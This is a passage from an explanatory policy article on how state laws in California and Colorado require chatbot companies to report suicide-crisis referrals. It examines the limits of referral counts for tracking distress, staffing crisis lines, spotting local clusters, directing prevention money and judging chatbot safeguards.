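In the last row, distress has to triple for the count to double, because the 50,000 false positives stay about the same. False positives therefore make the count understate real changes in distress, as well as show changes that didn't happen.

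California's report would contain the same number, 200,000, in all four cases. Colorado's two extra figures would distinguish most of these cases, but they could not separate every possible cause. If referrals rose from 100,000 to 125,000 and the correct share rose from 50% to 60%, correct referrals would have risen from 50,000 to 75,000. The figures would not show whether there were 50% more suicidal conversations or the classifier had caught a 50% larger share of them without making more false referrals.

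Officials need the classifier's sensitivity in both years to separate those two. Whenever a company changes the classifier, it could run the old and new versions on the same sample of conversations and report how many each flags. If clinicians also read a random part of the sample, they could estimate how many cases both versions miss. Officials would also need the dates of changes to the chatbot, the classifier and the definitions.

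The number of different people referred matters too, because one person can receive many referrals. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 recommended help again after an average of 0.01 of these refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash after 9.94. If every recommendation counted as a referral, the same user would add about one to Claude's total and 11 to Gemini's. The study counted suggestions to contact a friend as well as a crisis line, so the gap in official counts could be smaller. In both OpenAI product lines tested, the newer version was about half as persistent as the older one. An update like that could lower a company's referral count even if its users were just as distressed.

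### Reporting in three tiers

McBain and colleagues propose separating reports on conversations into three tiers. The first is crisis or high-risk conversations, where the main concern is whether the company detects danger and responds to it. The second is clinically framed conversations, such as questions about treatment for depression. Evaluators would check whether the chatbot gives accurate information and refers people appropriately. The third is broader emotional and relationship conversations, where the concerns include emotional dependence and whether replies suit the user's age.

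Separate tiers would prevent some misleading comparisons. McBain and colleagues contrast OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania with a Common Sense Media finding that 72% of teenagers have used AI companions. The figures measure different behavior in different units, so both can be right. In the doubled-count example, a company that began counting eating disorders could put many of the new conversations in the second tier, leaving the crisis count unchanged.

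But someone still has to decide which tier a conversation belongs in. A passive wish to be dead might count as a crisis at one company and as broad emotional talk at another. The study's two human reviewers had a kappa of 0.65, well short of perfect agreement, even on the simpler question of whether a WildChat conversation concerned mental health. Companies would need shared written examples of borderline cases and a common set of labeled conversations for testing their classifiers. The tiers also wouldn't remove the need for totals, error rates and counts of people. McBain and colleagues didn't test whether this kind of monitoring would improve anyone's health.

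### Staffing crisis lines

A crisis line's managers need to know how many people will call, text or chat at each hour, in which languages, and how long each contact will take. They can get nearly all of this from their own records. The 988 line's administrators publish monthly figures on contacts, answer rates and waiting times, which are much better for planning shifts than a chatbot company's yearly total.

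Referrals are also a poor measure of demand, because many people don't follow them. Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that only a minority of people call after seeing crisis-line information in a web search about suicide. If a chatbot made a million more referrals in a year and between 0.5% and 5% of them led to a contact, 988 would receive between 5,000 and 50,000 more contacts. It already receives more than half a million a month, so even 50,000 more in a year would add less than 1%.

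Chatbot referrals could strain a small crisis line more than 988. Oregon's law lets a chatbot refer users under 25 to an accredited youth line, where young people support their peers, instead of 988. If one popular chatbot switched to such a line, it could overwhelm the line's volunteers, but the yearly reports don't have to show which service users were sent to. Advance notice of the change would help the line more than a count published months afterwards. Companies could also report how many users tapped the link to each service.

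### Spotting a local cluster

A suicide cluster is a group of suicides or attempts closer together in time and place than chance would explain. Local officials who suspect one need reports for a small area within days, and a good estimate of the usual number of suicides and attempts there.

The new state reports can't provide this because they give one number a year, with no breakdown by county or age. A crisis in January 2027 would first appear in the California report due around July 2028.

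Companies could in principle release weekly local counts. In a county with 100,000 ChatGPT users, OpenAI's 0.15% estimate implies that about 150 users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 12, so ten additional teenagers in crisis would probably go unnoticed. If each county's alarm went off by chance once in 1,000 weeks, there would still be about three false alarms a week across the roughly 3,100 US counties. News stories and model updates would cause more false alarms. Google Flu Trends was badly wrong even though there were far better data to check its estimates against.

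Emergency departments are a better source than chatbot conversations. The CDC's syndromic surveillance program, which looks for unusual patterns in hospital visits, receives data from roughly four in five American emergency departments, often within 24 hours. Those records contain errors, but they at least concern people who came to a hospital. Coroners and schools may learn of a death even sooner. Conversation data might be useful once these sources had suggested a possible cluster. For example, a company could perhaps tell officials whether more local users than usual were mentioning a recent death. A rise in flagged chats alone would justify little more than a phone call to the local hospital.

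### Directing prevention money

A state with $10 million to spend on prevention has to decide whom to help and which programs to pay for. Death records and surveys already show which groups and places are most affected. The CDC's National Violent Death Reporting System records the circumstances of individual deaths. It combines death certificates with coroner and police reports, which may mention an eviction, an illness or the end of a relationship.

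Chatbot logs would be a poor basis for dividing the money between groups because of selection bias. In the earlier invented example, older men accounted for 87% of the suicides but 10% of the deaths that followed a disclosure to the chatbot. Dividing $10 million in proportion to those deaths would give older men $1 million, rather than the $8.7 million they would get in proportion to all suicides. Deaths aren't the only reasonable basis for dividing a budget, since a program for teenagers may also prevent attempts and years of suffering. But officials should choose such a goal openly rather than let differences in chatbot use determine the split.

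Colorado's draft rules wouldn't help officials notice the imbalance. Operators would report how many users they have in each age category, but the draft puts everyone over 25 in one category, so a man of 80 would be counted with a woman of 30. The figures would also cover all users, with no breakdown of who received referrals.

Logs could be more useful for suggesting what kind of help to try. If people who wrote about suicide mentioned unpaid rent much more often than similar users who did not, a state might try offering debt advice through crisis services, but it would need a trial to find out whether the advice helped. For now, existing research on prevention programs is a better guide to spending, though it may miss a new problem that people have so far mentioned only to chatbots.

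### Judging whether safeguards work

Conversation data are most valuable for judging the chatbots themselves, because they include the chatbots' replies, which death records and national surveys do not. A regulator needs to know how often a chatbot recognizes that someone is at risk, how it responds, and whether the person is safer as a result.

Referral counts measure only a small part of how a chatbot responds to a user at risk. In the scripted audit by Nepal and colleagues, all 17 chatbots recommended outside help, and 99.7% of conversations included that recommendation in the first reply. A regulator who checked only for a referral would have found almost no difference between the chatbots. But after the user first refused, eight of them stopped recommending help in at least half of their conversations. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 2% included a question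 about what made that difficult.

The ranking of chatbots also depends on which behavior the regulator chooses to measure. Gemini 3.7 Flash recommended outside help most persistently, but once the user changed the subject, it asked about their safety in only 0.7% of replies. The four Claude models rarely repeated a referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Nepal and colleagues note that nobody yet knows which approach leads more people to get help.

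Regulators could run scripted tests like these now, without any data from the companies, and repeat them whenever a model changed. But the simulated user never explained a refusal or changed their mind. The researchers also reached the models through an interface for software developers, without the extra instructions and filters that a consumer app may have, so regulators would have to test the apps as well.

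Only the companies can show how often real users refuse help and what happens next. They could report the share of flagged users who saw a referral, opened it, declined it or came back in distress the following week. Independent clinicians could review a random sample of conversations, including some that the classifier didn't flag, much as psychologists did in the Ash audit. Colorado's draft would require operators to explain how they find cases their protocols missed and to report whatever measures of effectiveness they use, but it doesn't specify those measures, so different companies' figures might not be comparable.

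A regulator could use good figures on a chatbot's replies to decide that the chatbot had failed to follow its own protocol, and order a correction. The figures would not establish whether the chatbot was safe. To decide that one protocol prevents more suicide attempts than another, the regulator would need randomized trials or linked records.

### When detecting more looks worse

Publishing referral counts could discourage companies from looking for people at risk. Suppose two chatbots each have 1,000 suicidal users, and the first company detects 800 of them while the second detects 200. If neither makes false referrals, the first will report four times as many referrals, and a newspaper might well call its chatbot the more dangerous product.

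The second company could keep its number low by raising the classifier's threshold, or by having the chatbot suggest contacting a friend instead of a crisis service. It might have a legitimate reason for either change, since engineers who get complaints about needless hotline messages have a reasonable case for showing fewer. The lower public count would also benefit the company.

The threat of lawsuits pushes companies in the other direction. Under SB 243, a person injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A company worried about missing someone may therefore refer anyone who uses an alarming word, including the novelist and the worried father. It is hard to predict which pressure will be stronger, and the balance may differ between companies. If it does, the counts will partly reflect how each company weighs the legal and publicity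 risks.

Colorado's accuracy figure would discourage careless referrals, but it could reward a company for ignoring difficult cases. A classifier that flagged only the most explicit statements might be right 95% of the time and still miss most suicidal users. Regulators should judge companies on both sensitivity and positive predictive value, preferably using test conversations that the companies haven't seen. They should also publish the referral count next to those figures, with a warning that a higher count can mean better detection.

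### The costs of acting and of waiting

Acting on poor data can hurt people. Hanson warns that systems that flag hypothetical remarks or ordinary frustration could lead to unnecessary interventions that invade people's privacy. The most serious of these is a police visit. Officers may handcuff someone who was in no danger or take them to a hospital against their will, and police have shot some of the people in crisis they came to check on. After one needless visit, a person may never confide in anyone about suicide again.

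The state reports can't directly cause police visits because they contain no names. The risk would come from a company's own alerts, or from a future law requiring companies to report flagged users to the authorities. If police visited 1,000 flagged users a week under such a law and one in ten was in immediate danger, 900 people a week would get a visit they didn't need. Colorado's draft suggests that operators describe when they involve the police, but doesn't require them to count how often they do. Requiring that count, along with the number of people who turned out to be in danger, would be one of the more useful additions to any of these laws.

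Decisions based on totals can also do harm, though more slowly. A county that wrongly announced a cluster could frighten families and attract the kind of news coverage that can contribute to further suicides. It could also spend money on the wrong group, leaving less for others.

Waiting for perfect data also has risks, since tens of thousands of Americans die by suicide each year. When Colorado's bill was before the legislature, state senator Iman Jodeh said the state could not "wait and see" before protecting people from conversational AI (Healthier Colorado (2026)). This is a good argument for requiring safeguards, and states required them without first establishing how many users were suicidal. It is a weaker argument for using referral counts to move money or send police, because a wrong decision about either can leave people worse off than no decision.

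How much evidence officials need depends on the consequences of a mistake. If checking a possible cluster takes $500 of staff time and catching a real one early is worth $50,000 to a county, it makes sense to check alerts as long as more than 1% of them turn out to be real. A police visit can do much more damage when the alert is wrong, so officials need much stronger evidence that a particular person is in immediate danger. Moving a prevention budget requires a level of evidence between these two, and officials can start with a small pilot that is easy to stop.

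If companies don't record the number of users, the classifier's errors and the dates of updates from the start, officials may never be able to reconstruct them, and the first years of counts will be useless for judging trends. Colorado's attorney general can require these figures by changing the rules, but California's legislature would have to amend its law.
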